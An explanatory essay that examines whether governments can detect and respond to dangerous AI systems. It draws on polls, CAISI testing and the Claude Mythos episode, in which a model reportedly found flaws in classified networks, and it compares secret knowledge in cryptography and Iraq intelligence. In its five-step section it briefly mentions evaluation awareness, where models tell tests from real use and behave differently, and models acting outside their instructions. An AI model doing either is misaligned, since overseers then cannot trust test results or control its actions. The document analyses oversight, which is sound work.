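# Can governments be relied on to detect and respond to dangerous AI systems?

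## What is the argument, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

The reliance argument is a common argument about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), and it goes roughly like this. If AI systems were really dangerous, the government would know, because it has experts and secret information that ordinary people lack, and it would step in. It hasn't stepped in, so the danger can't be that great.

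People reason the same way about medicines, and it mostly serves them well. Hardly anyone can test a pill at home, so patients rely on a regulator to have checked it and take the absence of a recall as some evidence that it is safe. Hardly anyone can test an AI model for dangerous abilities either, and most Americans want the government to take on the problem. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), about eight in ten US adults called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. But anyone who uses the reliance argument assumes that the government already does this.

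### The premises

Set out in order, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments have AI experts and private information that the public does not have.
2. Because of this, if an AI system were dangerous, governments would know.
3. If governments knew that an AI system was dangerous, they would act to stop it.
4. Governments have not acted to stop the AI systems that companies now build and sell.
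5. So those systems are not dangerous: inaction is a sign of safety.

Premise 2 is that if the system were dangerous, governments would know it. Premise 3 is that if they knew, they would act, and premise 4 is that they have not acted. It follows that the system is not dangerous, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. In practice, most people who reason this way use "would" to mean "usually would", which is why the conclusion is only that government inaction is a sign, not proof, that the system isn't dangerous. How good a sign it is depends on how often governments stay quiet when a system is dangerous.

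Premise 4 is weaker than it looks, because outsiders see laws, bans and press releases but not private contact between officials and companies. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a March 2025 essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at nearly all mental work), describes a scenario in which officials visit each leading company and ask, unofficially, to "just follow your progress". An alarmed government could carry on like that for some time. The secrecy that makes premise 1 plausible therefore also makes premise 4 hard to check, since officials who can hide what they know can also hide that they are worried.

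The argument makes two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that officials know more than the public, and enough to spot a dangerous system. The second is that they would act on what they know. Either can be true without the other. A government might understand a danger but leave it alone because the drawbacks of stopping it seem too great, or it might be willing to shut a system down but not know that the system exists.

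Even the claim that governments know enough does not follow from their having experts and secret information, because they may not have the right kinds. A state may know a great deal about foreign armies and still know much less about a new AI model than the company that trained it. Economists call this gap between a regulator and the company it regulates an information asymmetry.

### What "dangerous" means, and who is supposed to notice

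The systems at issue are mainly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry, searching the web and operating other programs. A frontier model may be a cheap product a year later, so lawmakers need a more stable criterion. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses the amount of computation in training as a rough one. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

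An AI system may be dangerous because a person misuses it, for instance to break into computer networks or get help making a biological weapon, or because it acts outside its instructions and does harm. When Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The difference matters to the argument for relying on governments because the two dangers leave different traces. Police and intelligence services have long experience of investigating people who attack networks or seek weapons, but if a model misbehaves inside the company that built it, the only trace may be in that company's own logs.

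An official may also conclude that a model could help an attacker but that the company's safeguards are good enough, or that the benefits outweigh the risk. Doing nothing then reflects a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which doesn't reassure a member of the public who would have judged differently.

Three bodies do much of the official work on frontier models in the West. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests models for the US Commerce Department. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. Both do pre-release testing, in which a government or outside body examines a model before the public can use it. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the makers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. The three differ a good deal in staff, money and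 legal powers. Intelligence and defence agencies also follow AI, mostly out of public view.

### Five steps from a danger to a response

Suppose a company has trained a model that can break into the control systems of power stations without human help. So far only the company's own engineers use it. For a government to stop the danger, five things must happen.

1. The government gets access to the facts. The model is in internal deployment, meaning that the company uses it in-house, often before or without any release. Officials will hear of it only if the company tells them, a law forces the company to tell them, or somebody finds out another way.
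2. The government recognises the danger. Somebody has to run an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and the test has to bring the ability out. Some models can tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently because of it.
3. The warning reaches those who decide. A tester's finding has to travel from a technical office to a minister or a president, past people who may soften it, sit on it or fail to understand it.
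4. Those people have the legal power to act. Knowing that a model is dangerous does not by itself entitle anyone to switch it off.
5. They choose to act in time. They must accept the cost to a large industry and the risk that a rival country pulls ahead, and they must do so before the power stations go dark. Regulatory capture, the steering of a regulator towards the interests of the industry it oversees, can stop them here.

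The first three steps make up the knowledge claim, and the last two make up the action claim. Step 3 is easy to forget because people speak of "the government" as if it were one person. But an engineer at a testing centre may know something that the head of government has never heard of, and then it is unclear whether "the government" knows it.

The argument for relying on governments holds only if all five steps work. If any one of them fails, the public sees nothing, just as it would if the model were harmless, so it can't distinguish a government that looked hard and found no danger from one that never gained access to the company. Even if each step works most of the time, the whole chain can still fail fairly often.

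The steps may be less separate than a numbered list suggests, because a leader who badly wants to act can often find the power to do it. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* applies this to step 4, arguing that governments readily write new laws in what they see as an unprecedented crisis, and that existing American law on exports and defence production might already cover AI. The legal part of the essay is tentative, since it relies on answers from two chatbots and its writer claims no expertise in law. But the general idea is plausible, and it makes step 4 a weaker barrier in an emergency than in ordinary times.

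A disaster can also accomplish the first three steps at once. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that puts a neglected problem on the political agenda. After a model causes a blackout, nobody needs an evaluation to learn that it was dangerous. Such an event can lead governments to act, but that doesn't offer the same reassurance as "they would have stepped in by now", which means they would have acted before the harm.

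### Failing to see and failing to act

*Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center prompted by the question of whether anyone would notice if an AI became conscious, sorts past cases into failures of detection and failures of action. Its clearest example of a detection failure is the Morris worm. In 1988 a graduate student accidentally released a program that copied itself between machines and halted about 10% of the early internet within a day. No agency was monitoring for such a program because nobody had thought one plausible. Once officials knew about the threat, they were willing to act, and the episode led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team.

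The Baruch Plan shows the opposite failure, a failure of action. In 1946 the United States proposed to put all atomic energy under international control, with inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the terms and had its own bomb by 1949. Both sides understood what the weapon could do. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had produced the first genetically modified babies, which the commentary also counts as a failure of action. Scientists had broadly agreed that such editing was not yet safe or ethical, but no binding rule prohibited it. China made it a crime only afterwards, so step 4 of the five was missing.

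Covid-19 is harder to classify. The commentary treats it as a failure of detection, on the ground that governments did not grasp that the outbreak had crossed a threshold, and cites a World Health Organization verdict that "February 2020 was a lost month". But the WHO had declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, so the warning was already public by February. Many governments failed at later steps, where leaders had to take in the warning and decide to accept the sacrifices that acting on it required. This is a reason to prefer five steps to a simple split between detection and response, because a warning can be public without having reached anyone who will use it.

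Failures to detect dangerous systems and failures to respond to them also need different remedies. More testers would not help if a president has read their report and prefers not to act, and a new emergency power is of little use to officials who have never seen the model.

### Who expects governments to step in

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast that governments will take charge of AI development. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he called it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He expected the national security state to get involved as the AI race intensified, and some form of government AGI project to exist by 2027 or 2028.

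This gives the reliance argument only limited support. Aschenbrenner wrote that the government would have to "wake from its slumber", so on his account it was inactive in 2024 because it had not yet noticed, and its inaction was no sign of safety. He also expected the state to intervene because AGI means power and rivals want it, rather than to protect citizens from it. A government that seizes on AI as a weapon may not have recognised that AI is dangerous to its own citizens, and it may speed the work up.

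*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* also gives evidence on both sides. Its case for government attention rests on history. States moved quickly to control nuclear weapons, missile technology and cryptography once they saw what was at stake. They slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and that of missiles moderately, but failed with cryptography. The essay argues that national security staff will recognise the stakes before elected politicians do. However, it considers governments unlikely to recognise the dangers of AGI at first, and it warns that state control could set off a more hostile race between countries.

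People who doubt that governments will act usually point to incentives. Much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders or after the next election, while the gains from fast AI development are national and immediate. Competition with other states also discourages governments from acting. The Los Angeles Times reports that President Donald Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Stephanie Stewart, a junior-high science teacher in Utah, complained about his policy that "we're just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want".

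Other sceptics doubt governments' competence more than their motives. The GW Regulatory Studies Center fears "institutional blindness to emergent capabilities", in which agencies would not know what to look for when a system gained an ability nobody had planned.

Another sceptical argument is that legislators have room to be ambitious when few voters care about a subject, but do the least that will satisfy voters and the main interest groups when many care. Public attention to AI is growing quickly. According to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026. This may not make strong action less likely, since public pressure also makes it harder for legislators to do nothing.

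Others think it could go either way. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes conversations with many people in AI safety who were "certain government won't intervene in time to matter" and with others "equally certain it will", and sides with neither. It quotes Dave Kasten, who divides US national security officials into a cautious sort who "have carefully managed deterrence for decades" and a reckless sort like those behind Iran-Contra, the 1980s affair in which White House staff secretly sold arms to Iran and passed money to Nicaraguan rebels. If he is right, the government's response depends a good deal on which sort handles AI.

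### How far people trust governments with AI

Large surveys on this question are mostly American, and they show little trust. For Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), pollsters surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government on AI, up from 62% in 2024. The question asked how much confidence people had in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively". Pew Research Center (2026) also published the full answers, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points:

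| Confidence in the US government | August 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 2% | 1% |
| Quite a bit | 5% | 4% |
| Some | 22% | 20% |
| Not too much | 41% | 41% |
| None | 21% | 26% |
| Not sure | 9% | 7% |

The whole rise in distrust came from people who answered "None". Adults trusted companies only slightly more, with 59% lacking confidence in them to develop and use AI responsibly.

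Part of this is partisan. Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Distrust of the government on AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and Republican leaners, and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and Democratic leaners. The Next Web (2026) cites a separate Pew survey from March 2025 in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. The swing seems to reflect people's views of who holds office much more than their views of whether federal testers can recognise a dangerous model.

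AI experts trust the government to regulate AI only slightly more than the public does. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, found that 53% of experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, against 62% of the public. eWeek reports that the samples were 1,013 experts and 5,410 adults. Experts at universities and at companies held similar views of the government, although they disagreed sharply about the companies, so the doubt does not seem to be just an industry's dislike of its regulator. The experts were surveyed in 2024, before the change of administration.

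Despite their distrust, majorities support government regulation and independent expert testing of AI, according to research by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security. When Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts outside both government and industry, 33% chose a new federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, 21% chose AI companies, and 17% trusted none of the options.

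None of these surveys included a question about the reliance argument itself. Someone can think the government regulates chatbots badly and still believe it would step in if a system threatened lives. The closest measure may be a question from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which surveyed 1,330 adult US citizens in February and March 2026. Of those surveyed, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Whatever they think of the danger, those respondents do not seem to take the government's restraint as a sign that there is no problem.

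## What do officials know about AI that the public does not?

Officials have private information about AI, including a lot on some subjects. Most of it comes from the companies that build the models. A state usually has to ask the developer before it can examine an unreleased American AI model, whereas it can photograph a foreign missile site without the owner's permission.

### Where the private information comes from

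There are four main channels, and only one of them works well without a company's help.

| Channel | Who supplies the information | Could officials get it without the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Company briefings | The company's staff | Rarely: only through a leak, a whistleblower or spying |
| Pre-release testing | The company supplies the model and officials test it | No, unless a law forces the company to hand it over |
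| Classified tests | The company supplies the model, and an agency supplies secret systems or knowledge | Only if the model is already on sale or free to download |
| Intelligence on foreign developers | Spies, intercepted messages and published foreign models | Yes |

Officials learn more from testing models before release than from company briefings, where they hear only what the company has decided to tell them and can't check it. In May 2026 CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so its testers could see what a model would do when it didn't refuse. Ordinary users never see this behavior, and CAISI's access to it is probably the best evidence for the first premise of the reliance argument, that governments hold information the public lacks.

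But the companies take part by choice, and they can also decide when to hand over their models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, all five major American developers had joined by May 2026, while CAISI still had no permanent legal standing.

CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with experts from several agencies. In these tests, the government contributes something no company has, such as a secret network to attack or knowledge of how weapons work. The results can be withheld even from the company that made the model.

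Intelligence on foreign developers is the most independent of the four, since spies don't need a company's permission. The public doesn't know how much the agencies know. Several Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download and test, so some of the subject isn't secret. American companies also detect some foreign activity themselves. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and notified the victims. It is unknown whether an intelligence agency had already noticed. Officials mostly use intelligence about China to learn how close its developers are to American ones, which doesn't help them decide whether an American model is safe.

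### Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026

The best-documented case of officials knowing first is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. The public learned of it by accident. On 26 March 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, among close to 3,000 unpublished files. In the draft, Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Two outside security researchers had examined the files, and Anthropic confirmed on the record that it was testing the model and that "human error" had exposed the draft.

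Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Axios named no source for the warnings, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed the briefings in April. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the government has to know about this stuff."

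The start date of the briefings is less certain. Citing Axios, Nolan (2026) wrote on 10 April in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that the warnings had begun at least a month earlier. If so, officials were warned at least two weeks before the leak and about four weeks before the formal announcement.

That announcement came on 7 April, when Anthropic (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic also briefed the American and British governments and published a 244-page system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Members of the public could not use the model, but from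 that day they could read that it was dangerous and roughly why.

After that, mostly details stayed private. Cyber Daily reported that Mythos had found thousands of major vulnerabilities and that 99% of them had no patch yet. Publishing a list of them would have helped attackers, so there was good reason for officials to know some things the public did not. Outsiders could also check part of Anthropic's claim. Nolan reports that researchers at the security firm AISLE found that free, downloadable models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted, though the researchers had an easier task because they already knew which code to look at.

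Officials also didn't all know the same things. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend American banks, power plants and other essential services. Soon after the announcement, Axios reported that CISA didn't have access to Mythos, although more than 40 companies and organisations did and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, was already using it. An Anthropic official had said that the company briefed CISA on what the model could do. The report about access relies on two unnamed sources, and both CISA and Anthropic declined to comment, so it is credible but unconfirmed.

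If that account is right, CISA, the agency that advises power companies on cyberattacks, had to rely on what the developer said the model could do, while some private firms could try it themselves. The NSA knew about the model's abilities in a way that CISA did not. Meanwhile, the Treasury and the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, were negotiating with Anthropic for wider access.

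### What the NSA's test showed

At a public hearing on 11 June 2026, Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He cited General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. *The Economist* then quoted the remark, and it spread on social media as news that an AI had hacked the NSA.

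Warner was describing an exercise in which the NSA reportedly used Mythos to probe its own networks for weaknesses, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article in *The Economist*, said it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and he regretted leaving out the caveats.

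The fullest account of the test is in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, from 23 June. An unnamed US official confirmed that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had run the test together, and that Mythos had found some vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official added that this did not mean Mythos had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

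It is fairly well established that a test took place and that the model found real weaknesses quickly. The claim that it "broke into almost all" of the systems is second-hand, and the one official who gave more detail described something milder. The date of the test isn't public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* suggests that the test explains why the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models on 12 June, but this is a guess, because the article dates the test to 11 June, which was the date of the hearing.

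Only officials could have learned even the milder version, since nobody else may test an attack on a classified network. The public heard of it only because a senator mentioned it in an open hearing. The NSA still needed Anthropic's model to run the test, and it seems to have lost access to that model within weeks. On 24 June, Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the agency no longer had access to Mythos because of the administration's wider dispute with the company. Straight Arrow reported that the June restriction had also cut off UK AISI, so the dispute had apparently left two of the most expert official bodies in the West without a model that both had reason to study.

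### How CAISI stopped publishing

Until 2026, the public got some of what the government learned about AI through CAISI, a civilian agency that could publish its assessments of models. This sharing ended in stages.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. By the following Monday the page had disappeared, and neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained why (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). In June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed an executive order on AI testing (also published in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*).

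The same article, again citing anonymous sources, reported that officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration put into effect an order President Trump had signed. The order set up voluntary government vetting of advanced models. Some officials saw the move as an attempt by security officials to take control of model testing that CAISI already did. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally.

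Later events support the report. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, confirmed that CAISI was still not publishing its research and had no permanent leader. By then the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

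Some public projects continued. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in July the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, announced a platform to grade how well models perform in selected areas. But a performance grade does not replace a finding about whether a model could help somebody attack a power grid.

Outsiders could not see the rules of the new testing system either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised its framework for voluntary testing in August but had not released it by 10 September. The NSA has a leading role in the programme. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but he did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official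 says* (2026).

All this widened the gap between officials and the public without officials necessarily learning anything new. CAISI had the same kind of findings as before, but people outside the government could no longer read them and now depend more on what the companies choose to publish. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argued that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by testers they pick. "Entirely" is too strong if it covers CAISI's unpublished evaluations, but it is much closer to the truth for what an ordinary American can read.

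The halt also removes one check on officials. When CAISI published an assessment, an outside expert could say that the test was too easy or that the testers had missed something. Only colleagues with the right clearance can raise such objections to an unpublished assessment.

### Knowing without acting

Some insiders have said openly that the government sees very powerful AI coming. In March 2025, Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's White House adviser on AI, gave the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein an interview titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". He expected extraordinarily capable systems within a few years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. He disliked the term AGI but thought it would fit them.

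Readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write, discussed *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* in a thread of the same name. One commenter argued that the government clearly did not know, because officials who believed what the AI companies were saying about their own plans would nationalise the companies or ban the work. Anyone who hesitated, the commenter wrote, did not "appreciate the gravity of the situation". The commenter was sceptical that AGI was close, but thought that even a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028 would justify drastic action.

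This reply and the reliance argument both depend on the assumption that a government that understood a serious danger would act. If so, a government that does nothing either faces no serious danger or doesn't understand the one it faces. People who rely on the government conclude that there is no serious danger, while the commenter concludes that the government doesn't understand the danger. Inaction alone doesn't show which is right, and both would be wrong if the government understood the danger and chose not to act.

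Other readers objected that Buchanan spoke for an administration that had already left office. One wrote that officials usually pass on what they know to their successors, but the new administration was deliberately breaking with the old one. Another argued that "the government" is too large and incoherent to know anything more complicated than a few headlines, although some of its teams surely understand AI and others would not know where to start. The Mythos affair fits that description well. It also suggests that it is more useful to ask which office knows, and whether anyone there can act on it, than to ask whether the government knows.

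### Could a government have a more advanced AI in secret?

Some people suspect that an agency such as the NSA already has an AI well ahead of anything on sale, which would make the gap far wider than described above. If so, officials might understand the risks much better than the companies do. Governments have had secret technical leads before, for example in cryptography, but building a frontier model takes far more people and resources than devising a new cipher, which a few mathematicians can do in an office.

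Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which a handful of firms design and manufacture, and data centres that use as much electricity as a town. A government can hide what a data centre is for more easily than it can hide the building, the power lines or a chip order on that scale. Classified budgets could conceal some of the cost, but a secret project would still have to keep up with companies that each spend tens of billions of dollars a year, or find a far cheaper method that all of them had missed. Buchanan told Klein that AI was unusual among revolutionary technologies because the Defense Department had not funded it. Nuclear weapons and the early internet began with government money, so officials knew about them from the start.

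The people who know how to build frontier models also mostly work for AI companies, and the government has struggled to attract them. In April 2026, it hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Burns gave up Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job, but the White House forced him out after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. The NSA has also borrowed expertise from Anthropic. Tom's Hardware cites a Financial Times report that about six of the company's engineers were working inside the agency to adapt Mythos to its needs, possibly including operations against networks in China and Iran.

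That is odd behaviour for an agency that secretly has a much better model. It would also be odd for such an agency to need Mythos to find vulnerabilities in American classified networks. This doesn't prove that no secret model exists, since its keepers might not share it with the people who defend those networks, and an agency with its own model would still want to know what attackers can get from the companies. No outsider has counted the chips in classified buildings, and there is less public evidence about China than about the United States. But all the visible evidence suggests that the American government gets its best AI from companies.

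A more plausible secret is one that a company keeps and shares with a few officials. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guesses that the public typically hears of a frontier ability about three to nine months after it first exists, and expects companies to lengthen this delay as their models become more powerful. On this account, a company would want the White House to know about a secret project, because a president who first heard of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already knew would be more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor.

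This is a forecast, and Anthropic was much more open about Mythos than the forecast suggests. If it came true, officials would know more than the public, but that would be little reassurance. The president would lack the expertise to judge whether the company had made its system safe, and the White House would hesitate to bring in many outside experts because each one might leak information.

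## Has secret information made officials' judgement better?

Private information about AI helps only if it improves officials' judgement. Secret information has clearly done this in some fields. The best examples come from cryptography, the science of codes, where people working in secret were years ahead of everyone else.

### Where the insiders were ahead

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to need a shared secret key, and by the 1960s the armed forces were struggling to manage all their keys. James Ellis, a researcher at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, thought shared keys were unavoidable until he came across a wartime report from Bell Telephone. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis explains that the report's unknown author had proposed a way to keep phone calls private. The person receiving the call adds noise to the line so that an eavesdropper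 can't make out the speech, then subtracts the noise, which no one else can do. The callers never have to agree on a secret. In 1970 Ellis proved that written messages could in principle be protected the same way, an idea now known as public-key cryptography.

His colleague Clifford Cocks made it practical in 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, keeps them private and gives out only their product, N. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. If the primes are 3 and 5, for example, N is 15. To send the number 2, the sender divides 2^15, or 32,768, by 15 and sends the remainder, 8. The recipient can use the primes to work out that cubing the 8 and dividing by 15 again will leave the original number, 2. Anyone can split 15 into 3 and 5, but nobody has found a practical way for an ordinary computer to split the product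 of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long.

Academics in the United States published the general idea of public-key cryptography in 1976 and a method almost the same as GCHQ's in 1977. According to NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, a tribute to the British researchers, GCHQ did not reveal until 1997 that it had developed both first.

The lead was longer with differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking codes. The attacker chooses two messages that differ in a known way, gets both encrypted with the same unknown key and compares the results. The key affects both messages equally, so it cancels out, much as adding the same secret number to 10 and to 13 leaves them 3 apart. Some differences between the original messages make certain differences between the encrypted ones more likely. With enough pairs, the attacker can work out parts of the key.

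The method appeared in print around 1990. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, disclosed that he and his colleagues at IBM had known about it by 1974, when they were designing the code that became the American standard. They built the code to withstand the method, and an attacker using it would need to have the target machine encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing. After discussions with the NSA, they kept the reasons for their design private, because the method worked against many other codes and publishing it would have given up an American advantage. Many people distrusted the insiders and wrongly took their silence as a sign that the code had a "trap door", a weakness planted on purpose.

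Coppersmith had an interest in defending his design, and he spoke up only after others had found the method. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that he told them shortly before their book on the method went to the publisher. But the code supports his account, since outside researchers had already worked out several of his design rules by studying it.

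GCHQ was ahead because it employed some of the leading specialists and gave them colleagues to talk to. Ellis points out that most scientists want to be the first to publish, but a cryptographer's work is most valuable when adversaries know least about it, so professionals gather in closed communities. AI's leading specialists mostly work for companies, so the IBM case is a closer parallel than GCHQ. IBM's own team had the knowledge, and officials had a say in what was done with it because the company was talking to them.

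Even GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography was less useful than it looks. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the agency had the mathematics but never understood what it was for. Soldiers communicate through a chain of command with people they already have arrangements with, so GCHQ's researchers did not see how much strangers would need the method to do business with each other, or that it could produce digital signatures. The first military device to use it came only in the 1980s, long after academics had published the technique. Someone who sees an AI test result first could likewise miss how an attacker would use the capability it reveals.

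### Iraq's weapons of mass destruction

A mathematician can check a proof alone in a locked room. It is much harder to check a spy's report about a hostile country.

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade unless someone stopped it. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Inspectors then searched for well over a year and found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

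A presidential commission led by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons. Nearly all their intelligence on mobile laboratories for biological weapons came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence was handling him, and American analysts could not question him properly. Some CIA officers doubted him, but their doubts did not reach everybody who used his reports. The commission also found that the president's daily briefings had been more alarmist and less nuanced than the Estimate. It found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions.

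In Britain, a committee led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, concluded in 2004 that much of the intelligence from human sources was unreliable or open to doubt. The committee also thought that the government's public dossier of September 2002 might have given readers the impression that the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was.

Secrecy made these errors hard for outsiders to correct. American officials gave the public a shortened paper that left out most of the detail about who disagreed and why. Readers learned that some specialists doubted whether Iraq had bought certain aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but not that the doubters included the government's own experts on enrichment. Outside biologists could not object that the case for the laboratories relied on one man, because only people with clearances knew that.

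Outsiders did get to check one piece of the secret evidence. In February 2003 the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency documents that supposedly showed Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. The agency's staff soon recognised them as forgeries, partly from mistakes about who held office in Niger at the time. The agency's director reported this to the UN Security Council on 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion.

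Secrecy doesn't explain the whole failure. Many foreign governments and independent experts also believed that Iraq had weapons, and Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years. The failure was also a false alarm, while people who rely on the government over AI have to worry about officials missing a real danger. But secret information hadn't prevented that mistake in Iraq either. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a nuclear programme far more advanced than Western intelligence had known about. Butler's committee thought that analysts had tended to over-react to earlier errors.

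### Do people with secret access forecast better?

Iraq is a single case, so it can't show how often intelligence analysts are wrong. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, note that many scholars and officials accuse critics of intelligence agencies of generalising from a handful of cases. Nobody could say whether the accusation was fair, because the American agencies did not systematically check the accuracy of their estimates. Some researchers have tried to find out how often analysts are wrong by scoring large numbers of forecasts.

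The best-known result comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events and called the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". In November 2013 David Ignatius, a Washington Post columnist, reported a participant's claim that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski 2021), a white paper for the company that grew out of the project, still gave the figure as "over 30%". If the claim were true, volunteers using public information would have forecast much better than professionals with access to secrets.

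The study usually cited for Ignatius's figure, by Seth Goldstein of IARPA and colleagues, compared the project's forecasts with those of the intelligence community's own prediction market, where analysts bet on events and the price served as the forecast. The comparison covered 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, report that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market. But that method pooled forecasts from ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler concede that there is no direct comparison of superforecasters with analysts. Fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, so his figure may have come from another source.

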